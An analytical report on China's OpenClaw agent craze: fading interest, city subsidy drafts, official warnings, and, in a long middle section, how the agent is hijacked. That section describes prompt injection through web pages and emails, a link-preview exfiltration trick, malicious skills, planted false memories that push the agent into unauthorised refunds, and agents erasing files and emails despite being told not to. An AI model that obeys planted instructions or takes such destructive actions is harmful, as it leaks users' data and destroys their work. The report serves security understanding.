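Global Voices noted in April that many people had lost their enthusiasm for OpenClaw in less than a month, once they learned how much time and money the agent took. In July, the Chinese technology news report *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (快科技, 2026) described interest as close to zero. It relied on Google's index of search activity, which is a weak measure for China because Google's search engine is blocked there.

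虎嗅网 (Huxiu), a Chinese business site, published better figures on 1 September 2026 in *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮*. Weekly npm downloads had fallen back to their level before the boom, and visits to the project's GitHub page had dropped from a peak of about 28.8 million in April to under 10 million. The project gained about 5,900 GitHub stars a day in February and March, but only about 800 a week by late August, when a rival called Hermes Agent was gaining nearly 9,000 a week. These figures are worldwide, so OpenClaw was losing ground outside China too.

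Interest in OpenClaw seems to have cooled faster in China than in the United States, though. On the same day, *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reported that the United States now had more instances than China. The article gives no totals, so the change could reflect growth in the United States as well as a fall in China. If the figure comes from another internet scan, it also misses home computers and hosted products.

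Capelouto also quotes a Chinese technology outlet that called OpenClaw a "relic of the past" and blamed its decline on the high barrier to entry and steep token costs. The quotation comes from issue 373 of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. Both explanations fit what users had been saying since March. Early versions of OpenClaw required an API key (a password for a paid model account) and typed commands, and users still had to pay a monthly bill after a free installation session.

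OpenClaw's developers fixed much of the first problem. Version 2.0, released on 31 August, is far simpler to set up and can use a person's existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription. But by then Chinese users had other choices. 快科技 argued that domestic companies' agents were easier to use, partly because each company could supply its own model along with the software. Alibaba had released another agent, MuleRun, in May. 虎嗅网 counts 83 funding deals for Chinese AI agent companies in the first half of 2026, up 131% on a year earlier, before investor interest dropped sharply in the second half. Some of the people who gave up OpenClaw had probably switched to a similar agent.

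## City subsidies for OpenClaw businesses

On 7 March 2026, the day after Tencent's installation event, Shenzhen's Longgang district published a plan to support OpenClaw developers and very small AI companies. Within days, high-tech zones in Wuxi and Hefei published similar plans, as did Changshu, a smaller city within Suzhou. All four were drafts for public comment.

### Longgang

The Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* has ten articles and a three-year term, but its starting date is blank. The widely reported 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) is in the eighth article and is an equity investment, so public funds would buy a share of the company. A one-person company would qualify if it were at an early stage and had strong technology, whether or not it used OpenClaw, and young founders would get preference.

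Gordon's article in Fortune gives the right amount for Longgang but wrongly calls the money a grant. Four days after the draft came out, the district's media office described the money in English as an "equity investment" in *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (Longgang Media Convergence Group, 2026).

Only the first four articles mention OpenClaw. Under these, developers could receive up to 2 million yuan for contributing key code to major international projects, publishing skills for Longgang's main industries, or connecting the agent to robots and similar devices. A company that bought or built an OpenClaw system could recover up to 40% of the cost, capped at 2 million yuan a year. Each year the district would choose some showcase projects and refund 30% of their cost, up to 1 million yuan. The articles also include a 30% subsidy for a "lobster box", a ready-to-use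 storage device.

Longgang proposed to pay at most 2 million yuan specifically for OpenClaw work, a fifth of the headline figure. Larger grants of up to 4 million yuan would go to showcase AI projects in general and to the operators of shared communities for one-person companies.

The maximum sums are also hard to reach because the subsidies cover only a percentage of spending. A company must spend 5 million yuan on its OpenClaw system to receive 2 million yuan at a 40% rate. A factory might spend that much, but a one-person business is unlikely to.

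Longgang attached no security conditions to the subsidies in its draft, so a company could collect all of them without showing that it had restricted what its agent could do. The district did promise to anonymise the public data it would open to developers, in areas such as transport and health care.

### Wuxi

Wuxi's high-tech zone focused its subsidies on manufacturing. It offered up to 5 million yuan for using OpenClaw or similar open-source tools to achieve technical advances in areas such as robots and automated inspection. Wuxi government (2026) confirms Fortune's figure on its English-language website.

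*多地宣布下场“养龙虾”*, an article by the state news agency Xinhua that the news site Huanqiu republished, summarises all four drafts. Under Wuxi's twelve measures, cloud platforms that install OpenClaw for free could recover their full costs, up to 1 million yuan. Showcase projects could recover 20% of their technology spending, up to 2 million yuan, and new companies could have a rent-free office for up to three years.

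Unlike Longgang, Wuxi included security requirements:

- Anyone deploying OpenClaw would have to obtain a certificate that it works with Chinese-made technology, which the zone presented as a way to reduce supply-chain risk.
- Cloud platforms offering OpenClaw would have to apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving software only the access it needs for its job.
- The platforms would also have to block access to folders of sensitive data and run regular exercises in which staff attack and defend the system.

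The rules for cloud platforms address real weaknesses in OpenClaw, because an agent can't leak or delete the contents of a folder it can't open. The certificate would probably help less, since software that runs well on Chinese chips can still follow malicious instructions hidden in an email. Xinhua's summary gives no penalty for breaking any of these rules, and it is unclear how they would apply to someone who installed OpenClaw at home in Wuxi without asking for a subsidy.

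### Hefei, Suzhou and the 10 million yuan figure

Hefei's high-tech zone proposed 15 measures on 10 March, with up to 10 million yuan in support per project. Jiemian News' *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom* reports that this total includes vouchers for computing power and subsidies for data, so not all of it would be paid in cash. Changshu offered up to 6 million yuan to one-person companies that use OpenClaw and win a place in a government talent programme. It also offered 30 days of free office space, lodging and meals, plus a subsidy for high-speed train commutes from Shanghai.

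| Place | Status in March | Highest sum for a project | Main condition | Security terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang district, Shenzhen | Draft | 10 million yuan, as equity | Early-stage one-person company with strong technology | None |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | Draft | 5 million yuan | Technical advance in manufacturing | Certificate, least privilege, blocked folders, exercises |
| Hefei high-tech zone | Draft | 10 million yuan, partly in vouchers | Eligible AI project | None in the press summaries |
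| Changshu, Suzhou | Draft | 6 million yuan | Place in a talent programme | Certification service for skill developers |

ASPI gave a single maximum for the whole group of cities. This is defensible as the highest figure among them, but readers would naturally assume that each city offered that much, which is wrong for Wuxi and Suzhou. ASPI also treated Longgang's investment as a subsidy for projects built around OpenClaw.

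By the end of the week, the 10 million yuan figure was too low for Shenzhen as a whole. On 10 March, Longhua, another Shenzhen district, published a draft policy for the AI agent industry that would provide up to 20 million yuan for key projects, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026).

### One-person companies

All four local governments wanted to attract "one-person companies" (OPCs). Xinhua defines an OPC as a business in which one person, working with AI, handles everything from development and production to marketing. Gordon defines it as a firm whose founder is the only shareholder. A restaurant with one owner and ten cooks is therefore an OPC under Gordon's definition but not under Xinhua's.

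The ambiguity matters when people cite statistics. *2026中国OPC白皮书* (2026), a white paper from the industry site opcquan, reports that China had 16 million one-person companies in June 2025, five months before Steinberger started OpenClaw. The total presumably counts companies with one owner, most of which may have little to do with AI, and it can't be used to measure OpenClaw's effects.

According to ASPI's summary, Anna Wu of Van Eck thought it premature to claim that such firms were reshaping the workforce without stronger usage data. The white paper's other figures support her caution. The median founder earned less than 7,000 yuan a month (about $1,000), and about 30% of the desks in OPC communities in four cities were empty in March. If AI agents were already letting many founders do the work of a whole team, their incomes would probably be higher. But some founders may have only just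 started, and low incomes in early 2026 don't rule out a larger effect later.

The empty desks also raise doubts about whether local governments were offering the right support. Longgang, Wuxi and Changshu all offered free or discounted offices, but Opcquan argues that founders need customers, cheap computing power and easy company registration more than office space.

### Why local governments joined in

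The drafts appeared together partly because the same national policy was behind them. AI Plus, the central government's programme to spread AI through the economy, has a target for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% adoption by 2027. The Wire China describes the target more narrowly, as the share of enterprises in sectors such as health care and manufacturing that have deployed agents in their work. On that measure, a company with one rarely used agent would count as much as one that had reorganised its factory around several. A district could therefore contribute to the target just by helping companies install OpenClaw.

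Baptista reported for Reuters in *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings* that all four drafts refer to AI Plus plans. Longgang also cites a city-wide plan for one-person companies (OPCs) that took effect on 1 January, before the OpenClaw craze. That plan aims for more than ten OPC communities by the end of 2027, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026). Longgang seems to have added OpenClaw to an existing policy because the software had become popular, which would explain why six of its draft's ten articles never mention it.

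Local governments were also competing with each other. Lu Xu, who studies Chinese law at Lancaster University, told Domino Theory that Jiangsu province, which includes Wuxi and Suzhou, felt pressure from neighbouring Zhejiang. Zhejiang's capital, Hangzhou, is home to the AI company DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree.

An official in an eastern province gave a less flattering explanation in Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments*. She thought many of the measures were "simply following the trend", and said that a government that didn't constantly talk about AI might appear to lag behind. Her province had little AI industry, so its only realistic option was to find more uses for AI. OpenClaw suits such a place because it is free and needs no local chip maker or AI laboratory. A year earlier, her government had strongly promoted DeepSeek's model, but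 by March its staff were mostly using ByteDance's Doubao.

The speed of the drafts fits the anonymous official's account, though she is only one source. Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, counts six districts that published OpenClaw drafts with nearly identical measures within a week. The Decoder's *China pushes OpenClaw "one-person companies" with millions in AI agent subsidies* treats the pace as a sign that Beijing saw agents as a source of growth. That may be true, but districts copying one another would produce the same pattern without any instruction from Beijing.

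Cheng also argues that districts were shifting from competing for companies and workers to competing for active agents and computing use. The refunds for OpenClaw systems and model fees support this. But Longgang also offered up to 100,000 yuan to graduates who moved there, and Changshu offered up to 2 million yuan towards a home. Most districts seem to have added the new kind of competition to the old one.

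### Local growth and central caution

Alfred Wu, an associate professor at the National University of Singapore, told the *South China Morning Post* that the split between local enthusiasm and central caution was predictable. In ASPI's summary of his view, local governments chase growth while the central government worries about data breaches. He also told Domino Theory that he expected a ministry to issue rules for agents like OpenClaw at some point.

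Lu Xu describes a similar split as normal in Chinese policymaking. The central government sets the direction and limits, local governments experiment within them, and Beijing then decides what to adopt nationally. On this account, Longgang's subsidies and the restrictions on state offices are parts of one system, though Fergus Ryan's comment in the digest makes them sound more like a contradiction.

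Xu's account fits most of the measures better, because the subsidies were for private companies and the restrictions applied to state bodies. On 14 March, after the central warnings, Longgang still held an "OpenClaw conference" where engineers from Moonshot AI installed the software for free. The district would probably have cancelled the event if Beijing had regarded local promotion as defiance.

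However, the policies overlap in government offices, so they don't simply allow OpenClaw in private companies and bar it from state offices. Longgang's draft lists "smart government" among the fields where it would reward OpenClaw projects, in the same month that central agencies were telling some state bodies to restrict the software. Futian, another Shenzhen district, went further and deployed a "Government Lobster" for its own staff. Shenzhen Government Online reports that this agent runs on the government's external network and uses its existing cloud security. A controlled installation like this may be compatible with a ban on employees installing OpenClaw themselves, especially as some of the central notices only required prior approval.

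Some support also came from the central side, despite its caution. According to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*, the state-backed National Supercomputing Internet Platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens over two weeks. At 580,000 tokens a job, that is enough for about 17 bookings like the Melbourne flight described earlier. The platform then charged 0.1 yuan per million tokens, or about 0.06 yuan per booking.

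Under a division of labour, somebody must also take responsibility for security at the subsidised private companies. Wuxi tried to do this by including security requirements in its draft. Longgang left them out and would have paid more companies to run an agent that central agencies considered risky. This is the strongest part of Ryan's criticism, and Longgang could have addressed it by adding one article.

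### Whether anyone received the money

There is no public sign that Longgang adopted its draft or paid anyone under it. The same is true of the OpenClaw measures in Wuxi, Hefei and Changshu. Some companies may have received money, since districts don't always publicise individual payments. But the large figures reported in March were proposals.

Even after a district adopts a maximum subsidy, a company that qualifies for it may receive less. Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区工业和信息化产业发展专项资金关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展实施细则* sets the rules for the district's older AI subsidies. It caps total spending and reduces every award by the same proportion if companies qualify for more than the budget allows. If companies qualified for 100 million yuan and the budget was 60 million, a company due 2 million yuan would receive 1.2 million. A company must also spend at least 500,000 yuan on computing power before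 it can claim the older subsidy for it, which would exclude nearly every founder earning the median income reported in the white paper.

Elsewhere, support for one-person companies got past the draft stage. The Jiaxing Municipal Government, in Zhejiang, adopted *嘉兴市支持人工智能OPC创新发展的若干措施（试行）* (2026) on 6 May, with computing subsidies of up to 2 million yuan a year for each company. In *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization invited companies to apply for vouchers for computing power, model use and data, and listed one-person companies among its priorities. Neither policy's title mentions OpenClaw, and Shanghai's model vouchers cover the cost of using AI models whichever agent a company chooses.

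## How OpenClaw can be hijacked or make costly mistakes

Fergus Ryan wrote in ASPI's digest that OpenClaw's "threat surface is not hypothetical", and the software's record supports this. By mid-March 2026, attackers had published hundreds of malicious skills for the agent, and its developers had fixed a flaw that could let an attacker take control of a user's computer. There was much less evidence of harm to individual users, and very little of it came from China.

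Three of the four dangers in CNCERT's alert of 10 March require an attacker, but a misread instruction can destroy data without one.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives the user's request, its standing instructions and the web page it has just opened as one stream of text. Nothing reliably marks the web page as information rather than instructions. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older software, where developers prevent comparable attacks by keeping code strictly separate from data.

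An instruction hidden in a web page or an email can therefore steer the agent, which acts with all the access the user has granted. Filtering out suspicious words offers little protection. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) point out in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that an attacker can avoid the word "transfer" by asking the agent to complete a payment process.

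In February, researchers at the security company PromptArmor demonstrated one way to steal data like this, as The Hacker News describes. Chat apps such as Telegram and Discord load a preview whenever a link appears in a conversation. Hidden instructions could make OpenClaw write a link to the attacker's website with private information in the address. Loading the preview would then send that information to the attacker before the user clicked anything.

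CNCERT advised users to isolate OpenClaw in a container, a kind of sandbox. A container keeps an injected command from reaching the rest of the computer, but it would not stop PromptArmor's link from leaking data the agent already had. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) recommends keeping passwords and financial records out of the agent's reach, which is better protection against such a leak.

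OpenClaw's developers usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also bypasses a permission check or the sandbox. This is reasonable, since they can't fix the language models that other companies supply, but it means an update is unlikely to remove the problem.

### Misread instructions

Unlike a button in ordinary software, which does the same thing every time, OpenClaw has to interpret each instruction, and it may take many steps based on a wrong interpretation. Tiezhen Wang of the developer platform Hugging Face told The Wire China that language models always have a small chance of choosing the wrong word, and that OpenClaw "will turn these wrong words into action".

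In the best-documented Chinese case, a consultant in Shanghai surnamed Luo asked Tencent's QClaw to sort his files into two folders. It permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports he had written for clients. Luo told The Wire China that he would no longer let AI touch his work computer.

An agent can also lose an instruction it had understood. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw shortens the earlier part of a long conversation to make room. Ying and colleagues trace a well-publicised inbox deletion, almost certainly the Meta case described earlier, to this process. The user had told the agent not to delete any emails, but the shortened conversation no longer contained that instruction.

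Vague requests are especially risky. Zheng and colleagues cite a safety audit by Chen and others in which the agent behaved safely in 58.9% of cases overall, but in none where the user's intention was ambiguous. The people queuing in Shenzhen were beginners, who probably write more ambiguous requests than programmers do.

Backups are the simplest safeguard, and a copy on an external drive would have spared Luo most of the damage. Users can also require the agent to ask before it deletes anything. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends enforcing this requirement through system controls as well as written instructions, because system controls stay in force when the agent condenses the conversation.

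### Malicious skills

A skill can contain scripts as well as written instructions. The instructions can steer the model towards a harmful action, while a script can do harm directly, without the model examining the code.

On 1 February, the security company Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public library. It found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign it named ClawHavoc, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. These skills looked ordinary, but their set-up notes told users to download an archive or run a script from another site. The audit proves that attackers were distributing malware to OpenClaw users, but it doesn't show how many people installed it.

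China's National Cybersecurity Notification Center later gave a very similar figure. In an announcement republished by Huanqiu, it counted 336 malicious skills out of 3,016 and called this 10.8%, although the correct figure is 11.1%. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had reported analysing just over 3,016 skills, so the centre may have been repeating foreign research.

Other counts include badly written skills, whose authors may have meant no harm but which can do as much damage as malware if they reveal a password. The security company Snyk found critical flaws that exposed credentials in 283 of 3,984 skills, or about 7%, according to TechInformed. The Wire China reports that Snyk found critical problems of any kind in 13% of skills across ClawHub and a second library.

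OpenClaw's developers responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill on ClawHub, while warning that scanning was "not a silver bullet". A study by Koc and others, which Zheng and colleagues summarise, supports that warning. The researchers compared three scanners on 67,453 submitted skills. More than 80% of the flagged skills set off only one scanner, and all three agreed on just 0.69%. The scanners check for different things, such as known malware or dangerous instructions.

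A scan can also go out of date. According to the Notification Center, 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetch material from an outside server while they run, and the skills' developers can change that material after the scan. CNCERT therefore advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to turn off automatic skill updates. Zheng and colleagues recommend using only the official library. That advice is sensible but incomplete, because the official library is ClawHub, where Koi found the 341 malicious skills.

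People could also download malware while trying to install OpenClaw. The security company Huntress found fake installers on GitHub that contained password-stealing software. One of them became the top suggestion in Bing's AI search results for people looking for the Windows version.

### Known software vulnerabilities

OpenClaw also has ordinary programming errors. The most prominent, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-25253, affected the browser-based control panel. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) reproduces the developers' description.

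The panel accepted a Gateway address from a web link without checking it, then automatically connected to that address and sent the user's stored token, which works like a password. An attacker could put their own server's address in a link and receive the token when a user clicked it. With the token, the attacker could connect to the victim's real Gateway, change the sandbox and tool settings, and run commands.

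Attackers could exploit the flaw even when the Gateway accepted connections only from its own computer, because the victim's browser was on that computer. A user who followed the standard advice to block access to the Gateway from the internet could still lose control of the machine.

Steinberger's team fixed the error in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gives the error's severity as 8.8 out of 10. Tencent held its installation event five weeks after the fix, so anyone who received a current version there was safe from this attack.

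On 9 March, the Western Australian government's security centre (WASOC) warned about six more vulnerabilities in versions before 2026.1.29. *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (WASOC, 2026) rates their severity at 9.3 and describes how malicious websites can take over an agent without any action by the user. The centre had received no reports of attacks on the state government's networks.

The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes a similar no-click attack called ClawJacked. Ying and colleagues use that name for CVE-2026-25253, which they say required a click. These are probably different flaws, so a user who had fixed one could still have been vulnerable to the other.

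According to the Notification Center, researchers had disclosed 258 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by March. The center classed 12 of the 82 most recent as critical and 21 as high-risk. Some of the 258 were found because the project was getting attention and more people were looking for errors. The developers' speed also contributed. Zheng and colleagues cite a code audit that found an average of three to five new security problems in each release over three months.

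Users can guard against known vulnerabilities by updating promptly. Zheng and colleagues suggest installing security fixes immediately but waiting three to five days for releases that only add features, in case they introduce new errors. Telling the two apart requires reading release notes, which someone who needed help installing the program might never do.

### Weak defaults and exposed control panels

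OpenClaw's documented setup for personal use leaves the sandbox and command approval off, so an injected instruction, a malicious skill or a misunderstanding can immediately affect real files.

These risks are greater when OpenClaw's control panel is exposed to the internet. An attacker who gets into the panel can type instructions directly instead of hiding them in a web page. They can also install a malicious skill or turn off the confirmation step that guards against mistaken deletions. Attackers can easily find exposed machines with unpatched vulnerabilities by running the same internet scans as security companies.

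MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, describes a case in which a security researcher hijacked OpenClaw with little effort after finding hundreds of exposed control interfaces on 25 January. The researcher read the credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file, then used the chat window to make the agent run its skills, and gained full control inside its container.

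Accounts of the default settings conflict. The Notification Center says OpenClaw accepts connections from any address by default and lets remote users in without a login. Censys says OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on by default, and that most of the exposed panels it found still required a token.

Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* attributes the open setting to older versions. OpenClaw's *Security* gives another explanation, which is that a regular installation is closed to outsiders but the ready-made container images accept outside connections by default. Cloud companies often build one-click products from such images, so a Chinese customer on a rented server may well have started with looser settings than a programmer who installed the agent on a laptop.

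Censys saw the number of exposed copies of OpenClaw rise from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week at the end of January. Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard's Jeremy Turner said exposure normally falls after the first scan for a vulnerability as people fix their machines, but new OpenClaw users were arriving faster than others were securing their copies.

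SecurityScorecard judged that attackers could take complete control of 12,812 of the 40,214 instances in its first count, or about 32%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* also reports that 63% of deployments were vulnerable, which presumably includes less serious weaknesses. CGTN turned this into a claim that over 60% had flaws that could let hackers take control, roughly double SecurityScorecard's 32%.

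The estimate of 23,000 active instances in China comes from a Notification Center announcement that the state broadcaster CCTV carried. The centre says 85% of instances were publicly exposed but doesn't explain which instances it counted to get that percentage. The figure can't be a share of all copies, because nobody can scan the ones on private networks.

On 31 March, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 internet addresses probing the port that OpenClaw uses, and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. CyberDesserts, which reports the figures, notes that other software uses the same port, so some of the probes may not have been aimed at OpenClaw.

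### How often attacks worked in tests

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measures how OpenClaw behaves once an attacker's material reaches it. The researchers ran the agent on a Mac Mini connected to real accounts on Gmail and the payment service Stripe. They designed 12 harmful outcomes, such as leaking financial data or issuing an unwanted refund, and tested four language models. Two of the 14 authors work at Tencent and ByteDance, which sell their own versions of the agent.

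Most of the attacks had two stages. First, the researchers planted something in the files that OpenClaw keeps between sessions, such as a false memory that the owner routinely approves refunds. In a later session, they sent a request that would trigger the harmful action. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the action without asking for confirmation.

The agent carried out the harmful action in 24.6% of trials on average when no material had been planted. False memories raised the average to 74.4%, malicious skills to 68.3%, and changes to the files that describe the agent's identity and rules to 64.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but its rate still rose from 10% to between 33% and 55%.

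The researchers then tried several defences. The best was a checklist the agent had to go through before acting. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cut the success rate of false memories from 89.2% to 17.5%, but malicious skills still worked 63.8% of the time because their scripts bypassed the model.

Another defence was to tell the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. This cut the share of malicious changes that got through from 87% to 5%, but the agent also refused nearly all legitimate changes. In the earlier flight example, it might never save the traveller's preference for an aisle seat.

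These rates don't measure an ordinary user's risk of attack, because the researchers delivered the malicious material themselves and treated every malicious skill as already installed. Newer models may also do better than those of spring 2026.

In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the Chinese products as well. The team, from Xidian University and the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, used 205 test cases covering 13 stages of a cyberattack, from surveying a network to destroying data.

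| Product | Supplier | All attacks | Stealing credentials | Sending data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | 16.0% | 7.1% | 0% |
| OpenClaw | Open-source project | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ArkClaw | ByteDance | 29.6% | 21.4% | 13.3% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | 40.8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu | 49.5% | 57.1% | 13.3% |
| QClaw | Tencent | 54.9% | 85.7% | 80.0% |

The overall success rates mix serious actions with fairly harmless ones. About two-thirds of the successful attacks on OpenClaw involved surveying a computer or network, often with commands a technician might use to fix a fault. QClaw's results are more worrying because it also disclosed credentials and sent data out in most of the relevant tests.

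The ranking doesn't separate the effects of the products from those of the models they run. The researchers tested QClaw with Claude Sonnet 4, an American model, but Tencent supplies it with Chinese models, so its customers might get better or worse results. A fairer comparison used Kimi K2.5 in both OpenClaw and KimiClaw. Attempts to move from one computer to another succeeded 8.3% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.7% in KimiClaw. Moonshot's changes to the software around the model apparently made the agent more capable of harm.

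Zheng and colleagues cite a third study, by Shan and others, in which OpenClaw's built-in protections stopped only 17% of attacks on average across 47 scenarios. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, cautions that most of the work examines single attacks or isolated components. Researchers know much less about how often attacks succeed against real users than about how each attack works.

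### Harm to users

Ryan lists deleted emails among the harms. Such deletions are well documented, but the best-known victim worked at Meta, not in China. Zheng and colleagues also describe deletions of archived emails and database logs, but they don't name a user or a date, and these examples may be hypothetical.

The evidence for unauthorised purchases is weak. *The first victims of OpenClaw have emerged!* (JackCui, 2026) describes a credit card stolen after someone left a remote desktop unprotected, which let strangers operate a browser. The post dates from 10 March, so ASPI could have seen this story or a similar one. If the story is true, a thief made the purchases, not the agent acting on its own. The Stripe tests show that an agent can move money without permission, but only in an experiment.

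Exposed credentials are easier to confirm. The researcher in the MITRE case read them directly, and SecurityScorecard found users' API keys visible in control panels. A Chinese security company included a private encryption key in the installation package of its OpenClaw product, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026). Attackers could have used the key to intercept users' communications, though the entry records no harm.

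An exposed credential can lead to financial loss if someone else uses it. City News Service, a Shanghai outlet, reports that a programmer in Shenzhen woke up to a 12,000 yuan bill (about $1,700) three days after installing OpenClaw, because a thief had used his API key. The programmer's account, which he posted on social media, is plausible because stolen keys are easy to use, but nobody seems to have verified it.

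Chinese internet users called people like Luo "lobster victims". Others complained that agents ignored orders or gave company financial data to strangers. Luo's lost documents are the strongest of these cases because a journalist interviewed him, but the account still rests on his word. It appeared after the week that ASPI's digest covers.

Official statements from the time give few details. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reported on 11 March that CNCERT said improper installation and use had already caused serious security problems. The Hacker News's account of CNCERT's alert identifies no victim.

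Some summaries presented these warnings as events that had already happened. OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, first states that OpenClaw had caused data leaks, takeovers and fraud, but later concludes that "no specific harm has yet been reported" and classifies the matter as a hazard.

Ryan's list therefore accurately described what people were reporting, but he grouped a confirmed deletion and confirmed exposures with a barely documented kind of theft. He also used the list in an argument about Chinese users, when the best evidence available that week came from outside China. Victims often have reasons to keep quiet, especially if they installed the agent on an employer's computer, so the small number of confirmed Chinese cases may understate the harm.

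### What updates have fixed

Updates have dealt with many of the programming errors. Version 2026.1.29 closed the token flaw. Version 2026.2.14 restricted another way to make OpenClaw connect to an address chosen by someone else, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026). Version 2026.2.22 stopped attackers from overloading the program with oversized media files. GCVE (2026) lists no known attacks using this last flaw.

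Any agent that reads outside material and acts on ordinary language is open to prompt injection and misread instructions. Malicious add-ons are an older problem that also affects browsers and phones, but agents make it worse by deciding for themselves when to use a skill. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University says that developers can repair vulnerabilities but can't easily solve the problem of an agent acting on its own, because that autonomy is what makes it attractive.

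A fix also protects only people who install it. People who run OpenClaw directly can update it the same day, but QClaw and MaxClaw customers generally have to wait for Tencent or MiniMax to add the fix. Someone who paid a stranger on Taobao to set up the agent in early March may still have the version the installer chose.

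## Official warnings and bans in early 2026

The first official Chinese warning about OpenClaw came on 5 February 2026, four weeks before Tencent's installation event in Shenzhen. Many more followed in March. Nearly all were advisory. Only workplaces and universities imposed binding restrictions, and they can control only their own people and networks.

| Date in 2026 | Issuer | Who it covers | Force |
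|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), part of MIIT | Organisations and individual users | Advice |
| Days before 11 March | Not public | Some state agencies, state-owned firms and banks | Binding in some workplaces, a warning in others |
| 9–12 March | More than a dozen universities | Staff and students | From safety tips to total bans |
| 10 March | CNCERT | All users, with a special warning for finance and energy | Advice |
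| 11 March | NVDB | Party and state bodies, companies, individuals | Advice |
| 12 March | National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center | Industrial companies | Advice |
| 13 March | National Cybersecurity Notification Center, under the Ministry of Public Security | All users | Advice |
| 17 March | Ministry of State Security | All users | Advice |
| 22 March | CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China | Individuals, companies, cloud providers, developers | Advice |
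| 31 March | TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | People and organisations running open-source agents | Draft of a voluntary guide |

None of the reports on the advisory documents mentions a penalty for ignoring them.

### The February warning

MIIT's NVDB collects and publishes information about software flaws. In its February notice, a month before ASPI's digest, it warned that OpenClaw was at higher risk of attack "under default or improper configurations", CGTN reported. It advised users to check whether strangers could reach their copy over the internet, close any access they didn't need, and strengthen logins, permissions, encryption and audit logs.

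This advice was sound for a system administrator, but a retiree would have struggled to follow it. That probably seemed acceptable in early February, because most of OpenClaw's Chinese users were technology enthusiasts. But Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were already renting out servers to run the agent, and NVDB's notice didn't require them to secure the servers first.

### The warnings of March

Official concern became much more visible in the second week of March. On 9 March the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a long interview with an IT official about the dangers of AI agents in sectors from finance to energy, according to The Star. CNCERT issued its alert the following evening, according to China Daily (2026). The Hacker News quotes CNCERT's warning that a breach in a critical sector could paralyse entire business systems. CNCERT sits under the Cyberspace Administration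 of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, according to Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026).

NVDB issued further guidance on 11 March, a list of "six dos and six don'ts" written with agent providers and security companies. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises the list, and Huanqiu republished the Chinese text. The title uses the word for "recommendations" (建议), but the body repeatedly uses the word for "prohibit" (禁止). For example, NVDB wrote that organisations should prohibit unapproved copies of the agent on their internal networks and prohibit giving it administrator rights.

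Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes some of NVDB's "don'ts" as "prohibited practices". That is too strong, because NVDB only recommended what employers and users should forbid.

Some of NVDB's advice was very practical. It told users to avoid any skill that asked them to download a ZIP file, run a script or enter a password, which would have protected them from most of the malicious skills that Koi Security found in February. For financial trading, it recommended human review and an emergency mechanism to stop an agent that keeps placing orders. Other advice was hard to reconcile with using an agent at all. For example, NVDB told users not to read untrusted documents, but an agent that sorts incoming email has to read them.

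A day later, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center warned factories that an OpenClaw agent on an operator's workstation might ignore legitimate commands, change production settings and damage equipment. In the Chinese text, which Huanqiu also carried, the centre advised companies not to give OpenClaw system-level permissions "in principle" and never to connect it directly to an industrial control network. It also referred them to existing guidelines and rules on industrial cybersecurity.

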